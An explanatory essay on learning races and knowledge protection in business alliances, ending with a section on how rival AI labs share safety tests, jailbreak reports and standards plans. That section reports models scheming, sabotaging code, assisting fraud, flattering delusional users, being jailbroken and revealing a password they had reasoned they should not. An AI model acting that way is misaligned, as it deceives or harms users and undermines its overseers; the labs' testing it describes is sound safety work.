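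The slower partner can lose ground to the faster one and still grow. Suppose two car makers each have 10 per cent of the market, and after ten years one has 15 per cent and the other has 12. The slower one's part of their combined share has fallen from 50 to 44 per cent, but its own market share has risen. Whether the alliance harmed it depends on how it would have done without a partner. The alliance may have harmed it if it could have reached 14 per cent alone, but may have helped it if it would have stayed at 10.

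### What investors expect

Yang, Zheng and Zaheer (2014), in *Asymmetric Learning Capabilities and Returns from Alliances*, tested the idea of a learning race more directly. They studied 610 R&D alliances in the American computing and biopharmaceutical industries between 1984 and 2003, and compared how well each partner could learn the other's particular know-how. This ability is close to relative absorptive capacity, except that it can differ between the two partners.

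They measured the benefit with an event study, which estimates how much an announcement changed a company's share price:

predicted return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Researchers estimate α and β from the share's returns before the announcement. If a company's shares usually rise 1.2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent (α = 0, β = 1.2), and they rise 3.2 per cent on the day of the announcement while the market rises 1 per cent, the abnormal return is 2 per cent.

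The better a firm could learn compared with its partner, the higher its abnormal return. The effect was stronger when the partners sold in similar markets and weaker when the alliance involved shared equity. Yang and colleagues think that similar markets make a learning race worse, and that shared equity gives firms a reason not to compete to learn. Together with Mowery and colleagues' results, this suggests that partners in equity ventures may transfer more knowledge to each other, and that it may matter less which of them learns faster.

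An abnormal return measures what investors expect when they hear about an alliance, before the partners have learned anything from each other. Investors may believe, as many managers did, that the better learner will win. The result is also a difference between the partners' returns. A difference of 2 percentage points could mean that one firm's shares rose by 3 per cent and the other's by 1 per cent, or that one firm's rose by 1 per cent and the other's fell by 1 per cent. The slower partner loses value only in the second case. Company size also complicates the comparison, because a gain of $10 million is 10 per cent of a company worth $100 million but 0.1 per cent of one worth $10 billion.

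Share prices can also rise for reasons other than learning. Oxley, Sampson and Silverman (2009), in *Arms Race or Détente?*, pointed out that an alliance may make its members compete less hard, for example because they no longer race each other in research. They tested this using the share prices of rivals outside the alliance, which should fall if the alliance makes its members stronger but rise if it softens competition. In R&D alliances in telecommunications equipment and electronics from 1996 to 2004, rivals' returns tended to rise with the partners' returns. Rivals' returns were also higher when the partners were direct competitors than when they came from different industries.

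The relationship was weak, with a correlation of about 0.07 in a sample of 166 alliances, so softer competition probably explains only some of the gains. It also does not easily explain the results of Yang and colleagues, because it should help both partners, not mainly the better learner. But since softer competition can raise both partners' share prices, a rise in both is poor evidence that either partner expects to learn.

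The slower partner may also become a better learner. In *Stand to Lose?*, Lin, Fu and Zaheer (2019) studied alliances in American high-technology industries from 1990 to 2006 and found that weaker learners became better at learning from their stronger partners over time, especially where the alliance involved equity or the firms were technologically distant. This gives a weaker firm a reason to join an alliance in which it expects to learn less than its partner, and helps answer Inkpen's objection that a likely loser would not join. However, some of the improvement could come from selection, if weaker firms that learned nothing stopped working with the same partners.

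### Do most firms want only access?

Firms that want only to use each other's skills have little reason to race to learn them. Grant and Baden-Fuller argue that this access is the main advantage of alliances and that it is efficient for two reasons. Complex products need many kinds of knowledge, and combining the work of specialists is cheaper than training one firm in everything. Specialised knowledge is also expensive to maintain, so firms benefit from using it as widely as possible. If the biotech firm in the antibody example can design ten antibodies a year but has money to develop only two, it can design the other eight for partners.

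Access is even more attractive when a firm does not know what it will need. Suppose the drug company could learn antibody design for $30 million or use the biotech firm's skill for $10 million per medicine. It will certainly develop one antibody medicine and has a 50% chance of wanting two more. The expected cost of access is then 10 + 0.5 × 20 = $20 million, which is less than the cost of learning, so the company should choose access. Access is also quicker, which matters if the first firm to sell a new product gains a lasting advantage.

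In some alliances, the partners' patents grew further apart afterwards, which fits this argument. Mowery and his co-authors also found signs of this divergence in one-way contracts such as licences, where the purpose is most likely access.

Al-Laham and colleagues tested the difference between access and learning on all 839 American biotechnology firms founded between 1973 and 1999. They followed the firms month by month until 2003 and estimated how each earlier alliance affected the rate at which a firm obtained patents. They modelled that rate as an exponential function, so a coefficient b means that each additional alliance multiplies the rate by e^b. For example, a coefficient of 0.083 means an increase of 8.7 per cent.

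| Earlier alliances of the biotechnology firm | Change in patent rate per alliance |
|---|---|
| Joint research with universities and institutes | +8.7% |
| Joint research with companies | +3.7% (weak evidence) |
| Licences from universities and institutes | No clear effect |
| Licences from companies | −5.2% (weak evidence) |

Joint research increased patenting significantly more than licences did, whatever the kind of partner. Al-Laham and his co-authors conclude that accessing another company's knowledge is largely a waste of effort for a firm that wants to innovate.

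That conclusion doesn't refute Grant and Baden-Fuller. A firm that licenses an antibody to concentrate on something else has no reason to patent more antibodies, and its benefit will appear in sales or lower costs. Licensing may also be correlated with fewer patents because firms that have run out of ideas buy them from others.

The study offers some evidence on how common each purpose is. On average, the firms had formed more than twice as many joint research alliances as they had taken licences from others (0.45 against 0.19). If joint research is for learning, most of these alliances were not for access. But the study excluded marketing and distribution agreements, which are mostly for access, and licences the biotechnology firms granted to others. Partners in joint research may also divide the work and learn little from each other. The claim that most alliances exist for access is therefore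 plausible but unproven, and it is probably less true of research alliances than of sales alliances.

The difference between university and company partners is more relevant to learning races. Joint research with a university raised a biotechnology firm's patent rate more than twice as much as joint research with a company did. Al-Laham and his co-authors suggest that universities are easier to trust because they do not exist to make profits, so the partners speak more openly. But they also note that biotechnology firms' science is closer to universities' than to drug companies', and the study cannot separate the two explanations. It also counts only the biotechnology firm's patents, so it cannot show whether the partner learned more than the firm did.

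### Unequal learning without a race

Recent work does not establish how often firms race. Rademaker, Friedmann and Lavie (2022), in *Knowledge Spillover and the Learning of Knowledge Protection in Alliances*, write only that "some alliances feature a competitive learning dynamic". *Structural Choices at Alliance Formation* (2026) offers a model in which unequal knowledge spillovers can give partners different private benefits. This difference is a reason to race, but the model does not measure how many firms did.

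The two older samples provide the closest thing to a count. Partners' patents drew closer in 24 per cent of Mowery and colleagues' alliances, and Japanese firms bought out 22 per cent of the ventures that Hennart and his co-authors traced. A race could produce either outcome, but so could friendly joint research or a parent company with spare cash. Races therefore probably happen in well under a quarter of alliances like these, unless many of them leave no trace in patents or ownership.

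The risk is probably greater for a firm whose partner sells in the same market, brings different skills and has no equity at stake. An example would be two companies that sell drugs for the same diseases and work together under a simple contract, where one is good at designing antibodies and the other at running trials. Being small does not seem a disadvantage in itself, since the larger firms in Mowery and colleagues' sample appeared to learn less.

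There is much better evidence that partners learn unequally than that they race. A firm would learn more if it had more uses for a skill or if its partner were more talkative, even if it was not racing. To show a race, researchers would have to see a firm change its effort because of who was ahead, and none of these large studies measured effort during an alliance. Schildt and colleagues found that learning rises and then falls over time, as it would in a race, but it would also fall in any project where the partners run out of things to teach each other. Staffing records would provide better evidence. If firms regularly called their best engineers home soon after their own learning peaked, while their partners were still learning, that pattern would be hard to explain as anything but a race.

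## How can a firm work with a rival without giving away more than it means to?

A firm can lose know-how even to a partner that has no plan to outlearn it, because engineers talk and visitors notice things. The simplest defence is to do less together. If two rivals collaborate only on research and each manufactures and sells by itself, fewer of their people meet and neither sees much of the other's daily routines.

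### Narrowing the alliance

Oxley and Sampson tested whether rivals use this defence. They studied 208 R&D alliances that began in 1996 and involved at least one listed maker of electronics or telecommunications equipment. They coded an alliance as narrow if the partners did only research and development together, and as broad if they also manufactured or marketed together. They counted partners as direct competitors if their main businesses fell in the same industry class, and used a shared home country as a rougher sign of competition.

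Narrow alliances made up 63 per cent of the sample. This is surprising, because research on product development suggests that firms bring better products to market sooner when the people who design, make and sell them work closely together. Oxley and Sampson argue that firms give up this advantage to limit what their partners can learn.

| What the partners did together | Alliances | Partners in the same industry | Partners from the same country |
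|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 131 | 15% | 66% |
| Research and manufacturing | 19 | 26% | 37% |
| Research and marketing | 37 | 0% | 38% |
| All three | 21 | 14% | 67% |

Their statistical model linked competition to narrow scope, as they had predicted. The link was clear for partners from the same country but weak for partners in the same industry. Of the 28 alliances between firms in the same industry, 20 were narrow (71 per cent), compared with 111 of the other 180 (62 per cent). Rivals mainly avoided selling together. None of the 37 alliances that added only marketing were between firms in the same industry, though about five would have been if such pairs were as common there as in the whole sample. Rivals manufactured together at least as often as other partners did.

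Fear of leakage may not be the only reason rivals hold back from marketing together. Competitors that sell together can fix prices, so they have to worry about antitrust authorities. Oxley and Sampson doubt that this explains their results, because American law had encouraged joint research between competitors since 1984 and joint production since 1993. But those laws didn't cover marketing, which is where rivals held back. The result for countries may also have another explanation, since a firm often takes a foreign partner in order to sell in that partner's market.

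Firms with less to protect were more open. Oxley and Sampson identified industry leaders from a magazine's 1997 list of the top 100 technology companies. Of the alliances with no partner on the list, 44 per cent were broad, compared with 27 per cent of those with at least one. Weaker firms may also have chosen broad alliances because they were in more of a hurry to catch up.

A firm can protect itself by limiting the scope of an alliance instead of forming a joint venture. Firms that manufactured together were more likely to set up a joint venture, and firms with a joint venture were more willing to manufacture together. Firms that limited their work to research more often used only a contract. This fits the idea that one protection can replace the other, though partners that share a factory also need a company to own it. There was no such link for marketing, so a joint venture apparently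 did not reassure firms enough to sell together. In several of the estimates, partners in the same industry were less likely than others to use a joint venture, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The study recorded the scope firms chose but did not measure what leaked. It therefore suggests that managers treat narrow scope as a protection, but it cannot show how well it works.

### What a narrow alliance gives up

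Keeping the partners' people apart protects tacit skill, but the joint project may need that skill to succeed. Suppose the biotech firm's partner in the antibody example is a rival, and the biotech firm would earn $40 million from a successful medicine.

| What the partners do together | Chance of success | Expected loss from leakage | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 30% | $4 million | $8 million |
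| Research and manufacturing | 60% | $12 million | $12 million |
| Research, manufacturing and marketing | 70% | $25 million | $3 million |

On these invented figures, the narrowest alliance leaks least but fails too often to be the best choice. If the partner were not a rival, the same leaks might cost only a quarter as much. The expected gains would then be $11 million, $21 million and $21.75 million, so the firm should choose the widest alliance. A narrow alliance also gives each partner less to lose by leaving. On Khanna's account of private and common benefits, this gives each partner more reason to race to learn from the other.

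Employees can limit what a firm shares with its partner without any decision by their managers. Martínez-Noya, García-Canal and Narula (2025), in *A Regulatory focus approach to partnering strategy choices*, describe how Nokia and its Taiwanese supplier Foxconn began developing mobile phones together in 2007. The work needed frequent meetings, but Nokia's engineers resisted sharing critical knowledge with a company that also supplied Apple and Motorola. Martínez-Noya and colleagues consider this too cautious, but that is hard to judge because nobody can observe what Foxconn would have learned if the engineers had been more open.

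When Apple engaged Microsoft to write applications for the Macintosh, it tried to control what Microsoft saw, but Microsoft still learned enough about Apple's graphical interface to help it develop its own. It is hard to write software for an interface without learning how the interface works, and limiting the scope of a collaboration cannot protect knowledge that the partner needs for its share of the work.

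### Shared equity

In an equity joint venture, each partner puts in money that it could lose if the venture collapsed. Economists call this a mutual hostage. Suppose the drug company and the biotech firm each own half of a venture worth $60 million, and the drug company is considering secretly using the biotech firm's methods for its own cancer medicines. If the biotech firm found out and the venture collapsed, the drug company would lose its $30 million stake. With an even chance of discovery, its expected loss is $15 million. It would expect to gain from secret use if the methods were worth $20 million to it elsewhere, but not if they were worth $10 million. The venture's shared board raises the chance of discovery, which makes the stake a stronger deterrent.

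Equity deters deliberate misuse of knowledge, but it doesn't prevent unguarded remarks. Mowery and colleagues' results suggest that partners in joint ventures pass each other more knowledge than partners under contract. In the survey by Kale and colleagues, companies with equity alliances did not report clearly better protection of their skills than companies without such alliances.

### Dividing the work

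Partners can split a project into modules and agree on the interfaces, meaning what each part must receive and deliver. For example, a biotech firm could design antibodies at its own site and send a drug company samples with data on how strongly they bind and how long they keep. The drug company could then run trials without knowing how the biotech firm chose the antibodies. Its chemists could still analyse the samples, so this arrangement protects the biotech firm's method better than its product.

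This works only if the partners can specify the interfaces in advance. If the antibody forms clumps at the dose patients need, the designers and the people who run the trials may have to solve the problem together, which means explaining some of their methods to each other. The more new problems a project raises, the more exceptions it needs, until little of the division remains in practice. Modules therefore suit the improvement of known products better than attempts at something new.

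A firm can protect its other projects by assigning separate staff to the alliance. If the biotech firm assigns chemists who have never worked on those projects, they cannot reveal them in casual conversation with the drug company's staff. But these chemists may not be its best, and they have fewer colleagues at home to whom they can pass on what they learn, so the separation also limits how much the firm learns from its partner.

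Some firms may prefer to send all of the partner's requests for information through one person, a gatekeeper. An engineer may see no harm in answering one question about cell cultures, but a gatekeeper who has seen the previous nine can notice that the answers together would reveal the method. The gatekeeper has to understand the science well enough to notice this, and such people are scarce. A gatekeeper can also become a bottleneck. If the drug company sends 20 requests a week and the gatekeeper can clear 15, then 60 are waiting after 12 weeks, and a new request takes about a month. By then the two firms' chemists will probably have started asking each other directly.

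### Contracts and patents

A non-disclosure agreement forbids a partner from passing on or reusing certain information. It works best when a court can compare, for example, a formula in a biotech firm's records with the same formula in a drug company's files. It works badly for hints, because a partner can use them without leaving a copy. For example, a chemist at the drug company might hear that a method failed and therefore never try it.

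A patent gives the owner rights even against a partner that fully understands the invention. But the owner has to publish the invention to get the patent, and may never discover that the partner is using a patented method in its laboratory. A licence can set narrower limits, such as letting a drug company use a method for inflammatory diseases but not for cancer. These terms govern what a partner may do with information, but have little effect on what its employees notice. At NUMMI, the FTC's limits on data sharing did little to slow learning on the factory floor.

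### Paying an outsider to do the research

Rivals can avoid most contact with each other by hiring a third party to do the work. Each receives the results without opening its laboratories to the others. In *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski examined the contracts of 142 research ventures registered under the 1984 American law that reduces the damages members risk under antitrust rules. Of the 128 ventures Majewski classified by type, 56 had given most of the research to an outsider. Nearly all of these 56 split the cost equally.

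Rivals were the most likely to outsource. For an average venture, a one-standard-deviation increase in the members' industry overlap raised the estimated chance of outsourcing from 47 per cent to nearly 72 per cent. Only 19 of the 128 ventures let scientists move between the members' laboratories, and rivals were less likely to allow it. In another group of ventures, the members divided the research among themselves and kept the rights to their own results, an arrangement that Majewski compares to ordinary buying and selling.

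Majewski sees outsourcing as a way to avoid leakage, but it also prevents free-riding. If the members did the research themselves, each might hold back effort because its rivals would share the results. Members cannot hold back effort when they split the bill for an outsider to do the work. The contracts do not show which problem worried the members more, and they may not be typical, since only about 15 per cent of registered ventures had submitted theirs.

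Outsourcing saves money by avoiding duplicate research, but the members lose most of the chance to combine their skills. Even if all the members receive the same report, a company with a strong research staff will learn more from it, for the reasons Cohen and Levinthal gave.

### Choosing the partner

A firm can avoid some of these problems by working with a company that is not a rival. For *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures*, Dyer and Powell interviewed companies in 18 government-funded ventures whose technology had uses in the car industry. They concluded that direct competitors trusted each other less and shared less information, and that ventures with more than eight members were less successful. They also thought ventures between competitors might turn out either very badly or very well, but 18 cases are too few to settle this.

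Firms may also prefer partners they know. Li, Eden and colleagues (2008), in *Friends, Acquaintances, or Strangers?*, sorted the partners in 1,159 R&D alliances into those three groups by previous alliance experience. The more radical the innovation the partners wanted, the more likely they were to be friends rather than strangers. This makes sense because neither side in a radical project can list in advance what it will have to reveal, so a contract protects it less and its experience with the partner matters more.

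However, firms preferred strangers to acquaintances, which is odd if trust grows steadily with familiarity. Perhaps an acquaintance has seen enough to know where a firm's valuable knowledge lies, but does too little business with the firm to worry about losing that business. Selection could also produce this pattern, because firms that enjoyed their first alliance may soon become friends, leaving mostly disappointing partners as acquaintances.

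A firm that stays with familiar partners can miss a better one. Martínez-Noya and colleagues give the example of the aircraft maker Embraer, which had long bought its engines from General Electric. In 2008 Pratt & Whitney developed an engine that was 10 to 15 per cent more efficient than others used in regional jets. Embraer did not choose it until 2013, later than many of its competitors. Loyalty may explain only part of the delay, because an aircraft maker also has good reason to wait until a new engine has flown for a few years.

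### Does trust cost a firm its secrets?

Kale and colleagues found that learning from a partner and protecting one's own skills went together, although much of the research on alliances had assumed that a firm must trade one against the other. They sent questionnaires to 592 companies with annual sales above $50 million, in industries such as drugs, computers and telecommunications, and received 212 complete responses. Each company picked one alliance, and one manager rated statements about it from 1 to 7. Five statements measured "relational capital", meaning close contact, trust, respect, friendship and reciprocity between the people on the two sides. Three covered what the company had learned from its partner, and two covered whether it had protected its core skills and "crown jewels".

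Kale and colleagues found that relational capital correlated with both learning (0.68) and protection (0.45). Learning and protection also correlated positively with each other (0.39), whereas a strict trade-off would make that correlation negative. They explain that people who trust each other speak more freely, but are also less willing to take what the other side has asked them to leave alone.

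The evidence that trust helps learning is stronger than the evidence that it helps protection. Both links were clear in a simple regression, but when the researchers estimated all the relationships together, trust no longer had a clear link with protection (p = 0.13). The way partners handled conflict did have a clear link with protection. Companies scored highly on conflict handling if, for example, they watched for early signs of conflict, solved problems jointly and involved top managers from both sides. These practices give partners a chance to agree on what is off limits and to notice when someone ignores the agreement. Regular procedures may therefore protect a firm better than trust alone.

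All these answers came from one side of each alliance. Managers who describe a warm relationship also tend to believe that their company has kept its secrets, but the answers don't show whether it has. A manager who trusts a partner has less reason to look for leaks, so trust could raise the protection score regardless of how much the partner has taken. Researchers could check by asking the partner too. If the biotech firm's manager says the firm has protected all its core skills, but the drug company's manager reports having acquired one of them, the biotech manager is probably mistaken.

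Because only one partner in each alliance answered the survey, the correlation between learning and protection could also come from firms that won a learning race, since a winner would report that it learned a lot and lost little. To show that partners can escape the trade-off, researchers would have to find alliances in which both sides learned a lot and kept what they wanted to keep.

### Knowledge that would leak anyway

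Some knowledge is hardly worth defending because rivals will soon have it whatever its owner does. Ouchi and Bolton call this leaky property and argue that firms acting alone will not produce enough of it. As Dyer and Powell summarise the argument, firms can develop private property alone, and universities and government laboratories are well suited to developing public property, but leaky property is too risky for a single firm because it cannot keep enough of the benefit.

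Suppose a better test of whether antibodies stay stable would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of four drug companies. If the others could copy it within months, a company that developed it alone would lose $6 million. If all four shared the cost, each would pay $2.5 million and gain $1.5 million. The knowledge would spread in either case, but the companies have a reason to produce it only if they share the cost. *The new joint R&D* (Ouchi, 1989) justifies collaboration between competitors on this basis for technologies that many companies will eventually use in much the same way.

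The argument has two weak points. First, each company would do better if the other three paid for the test and it copied the result for nothing. The three would spend $3.3 million each and still come out ahead. This is one reason Ouchi and Bolton want governments to help bring such groups together. Second, competition can pass the benefit on to customers. If lower prices took $3 million of each company's $4 million, no company would recover its $2.5 million share of the cost, even though the test would still be worth developing for society as a whole.

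A firm can use the same reasoning to decide what to guard. The biotech firm might share its stability test freely, since others would soon work it out, and reserve its gatekeepers and lawyers for protecting how it chooses candidates.

### Comparing the defences

Li and colleagues conclude that firms use the choice of partner, the legal form and the scope of an alliance as substitute ways to protect their knowledge, so a firm that is strict about one can be less strict about another. They are only partial substitutes, because each protects against a different kind of leak.

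| Defence | What it blocks | What it lets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Sight of the firm's factories and customers | Whatever the joint research itself requires | Slower development and a higher risk of failure |
| Shared equity | Deliberate misuse worth less than the stake at risk | Unguarded remarks and skills seen at a shared site | Capital and slower decisions |
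| Modules | The methods behind each part | The finished part, which the partner can analyse | Delay when a problem crosses an interface |
| Separate sites and staff | Tacit skill and knowledge of other projects | Whatever the alliance's own staff know | Weaker staff on the project and less learning brought home |
| Gatekeeper | Careless answers and revealing series of questions | Conversations that bypass the gatekeeper | Delay and the time of a scarce expert |
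| Non-disclosure agreement | Copying of documents and formulas | Hints, comparisons and the names of key people | Legal fees and the difficulty of proof |
| Patents and limited licences | Open use of an invention beyond the agreed field | Hidden use inside the partner's laboratory | Publication of the invention |
| Outside research organisation | Most contact between the members | Results, which the ablest member can use best | The chance to combine the members' skills |
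| Familiar partner | Misuse by a firm that wants future business | Leaks through open conversation | Better partners among strangers |
| Trust and regular handling of conflict | Taking what the firm has declared off limits | Leaks that trusting managers overlook | Managers' time |

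## What do rival AI labs share when they work together on safety?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build the most capable AI models, but they also cooperate on making them safe. These and other labs share test results, reports of attacks and weaknesses, and plans for common standards. Rival labs do not develop models together in any arrangement that has become public, so each sees far less of the others than General Motors saw of Toyota at NUMMI.

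### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. No other rival labs are publicly known to have examined each other's work as closely.

Each lab tested only models that its rival had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, which lets a customer's software send questions to a model and receive answers (OpenAI, 2025). The labs' access differed from an ordinary customer's mainly in that each lab relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests.

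API access let OpenAI read some of Claude's reasoning, the text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. It did not reveal the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), its training data or its developer's methods. In one case, OpenAI could see from the reasoning that Opus 4 had recognised a user's attempt to trick it into revealing a password and had written that it should not comply, but the model then revealed the password anyway.

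OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- instruction hierarchy, meaning whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's when they conflict;
- jailbreaking, meaning whether users can get around the safeguards trained into a model;
- hallucination, meaning how often a model states something false as fact;
- scheming, meaning whether a model deceives people or secretly works against their instructions.

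Claude models did well on the instruction hierarchy tests but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. In the hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more false statements. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming overall.

Anthropic tested, among other things, whether models would help people do harm, flatter users or report wrongdoing. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, no model behaved egregiously. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4 in most respects, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, especially by cooperating more with harmful requests. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* adds that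 Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 both tended to agree with users who seemed delusional.

Both labs published unflattering results about their own models, so the exercise was more than advertising. But it is a poor basis for ranking the models, and OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions. For one test, OpenAI took conversations that people had found, at its request, to make its own models break their instructions, and replayed them to Claude. Suppose two models each fail in 10 per cent of conversations, independently of each other. If testers keep only the conversations in which the first model failed, the second will fail in only about 10 per cent of them. Claude's good result on this test is therefore unsurprising.

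OpenAI reports that Anthropic's results mostly confirmed OpenAI's existing research priorities. It also found some of Anthropic's scenarios new and useful, such as those about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. So each lab learned something about how the other designs tests and how its own models performed. Other labs could learn much of this from the published reports without taking part.

Anthropic expected such joint tests to remain rare, according to eWeek. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two labs had nearly reached an agreement. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) says the deal reached the contracts stage before the companies dropped it.

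A lab can also test a rival's public models without an agreement. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 study in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other things. Anthropic has open-sourced two of its testing tools, Petri and Bloom. An agreement mainly adds the rival's help, including its willingness to relax safeguards.

### Warning each other about threats

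Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta are now members too. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share certain information about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data;
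- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to break into a lab's systems;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or to act autonomously.

If Google discovers a phrase that makes its model ignore its safeguards, it can send the phrase to Anthropic, which can try it on Claude the same day. Neither lab has to explain how it trained its model. A Forum member may therefore see less of a rival's models than OpenAI and Anthropic saw in their tests, but more of the information that the rival would not publish. Reports about capabilities of concern may also reveal how advanced a rival's model is.

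By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The protocols and guidance go beyond warnings because they concern how a lab makes its models safer.

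Sharing is voluntary, so each member decides what to hold back. The Forum's update does not report how much each member contributed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange is even. The full agreement is not public either. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The commenter still sees value in a private channel, since a lab may show rivals safety research that it would not publish.

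At first the agreement covered only members. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also describes how a developer might voluntarily brief a government on a new capability or early internal test results, and argues that clearer legal protections would encourage such sharing.

Some members also use the Forum to protect their models from imitation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three labs were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation is training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and it is adversarial when it violates the teacher model's terms of service.

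The Forum's executive director told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This makes distillation a safety problem, but the labs also have a commercial reason to stop it, because a copy may compete with the original. Sharing information could help labs detect it. In a hypothetical case, a lab may notice if somebody sends it 30,000 suspicious questions. If the same person sends 10,000 to each of three labs, each may overlook them unless the labs compare what they have seen.

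Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in August 2025 because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. The two labs published their tests of each other that same month.

### Planning common standards

OpenAI disclosed on 15 September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. The labs had started discussing a standards body before then, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

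The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US securities industry regulates brokers.

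Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. The three companies then decided to set up the body themselves, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

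The fullest account of its proposed work is a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Authority would:

- support tests by third parties before a lab deploys a model;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specify how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

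The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had enough resources.

The choice between independent auditors and a body run jointly by the labs would affect how much the labs see of each other. If independent auditors do the testing, a lab may never see its rivals' detailed results. A joint body would need strict rules about which of its staff could see each lab's results. The labs are already cautious about outside testers. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published because they were worried about trade secrets.

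The first round of evaluations would not cover Meta or many developers of open-source models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta would share threat reports with the three labs through the Forum but have no settled role in the new body. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading labs of trying to form a "cartel" that would write the rules for everyone else.

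Gomez has a point about who writes the rules, since the founders could choose tests that suit their own models or that smaller companies cannot afford. But companies outside the first round would also avoid its costs. Much depends on the membership rules, which the working group had not settled.

As of 28 September 2026, the Authority was still a plan. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 and were considering candidates for chief executive. They had not explained how the Authority would enforce its standards.

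### Antitrust limits

Competitors that coordinate may break antitrust law, and the labs disagree about how much this restricts cooperation on safety. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, through a standards body or antitrust waivers. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and pointed out that airlines already share sensitive safety information. The legal risk probably depends on what the labs agree to do. Some legal experts think a coordinated pause could count as an illegal restriction of output, while others think existing guidance on sharing cybersecurity information could cover safety cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked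 for both an exemption and new regulation, which could keep out competitors.

In June 2026 Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. In July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill with a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By mid-September lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill.

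### Are these strategic alliances?

The table classifies what the labs exchange.

| Arrangement | Labs | What they exchange | What a lab can keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of each other's models, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Test results, and some working methods for designing tests | Weights, training methods and unreleased models |
| Forum agreement, since March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Threat reports, and some working methods for safety | Anything it chooses not to report |
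| Detection of distillation, reported April 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Threat reports | How it built the model that others are copying |
| Standards Authority, planned | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Standards | Not yet decided |

In each of these arrangements, the labs do their own work and pass on finished results or warnings, so none is the kind of research and development alliance that most studies of learning races cover.

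The Forum is still a strategic alliance in the broad sense of firms working for a shared purpose, and it resembles a consortium. Besides sharing information, it has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, according to Meserole. The 2025 tests were also an alliance in this sense, though a brief one with a single task, and the Authority would be one if the labs launched it.

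Safety exchanges between rival AI labs most resemble alliances in which the partners divide the work and keep their staff apart. In the 2025 tests, for instance, Anthropic gained access to OpenAI's testing skills without having to acquire them. Evidence from joint laboratories and shared factories is therefore only a rough guide to what these labs learn from each other. It would be more relevant if their researchers worked side by side on unreleased models.

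## Would joint AI safety work leak capability know-how, and to whom?

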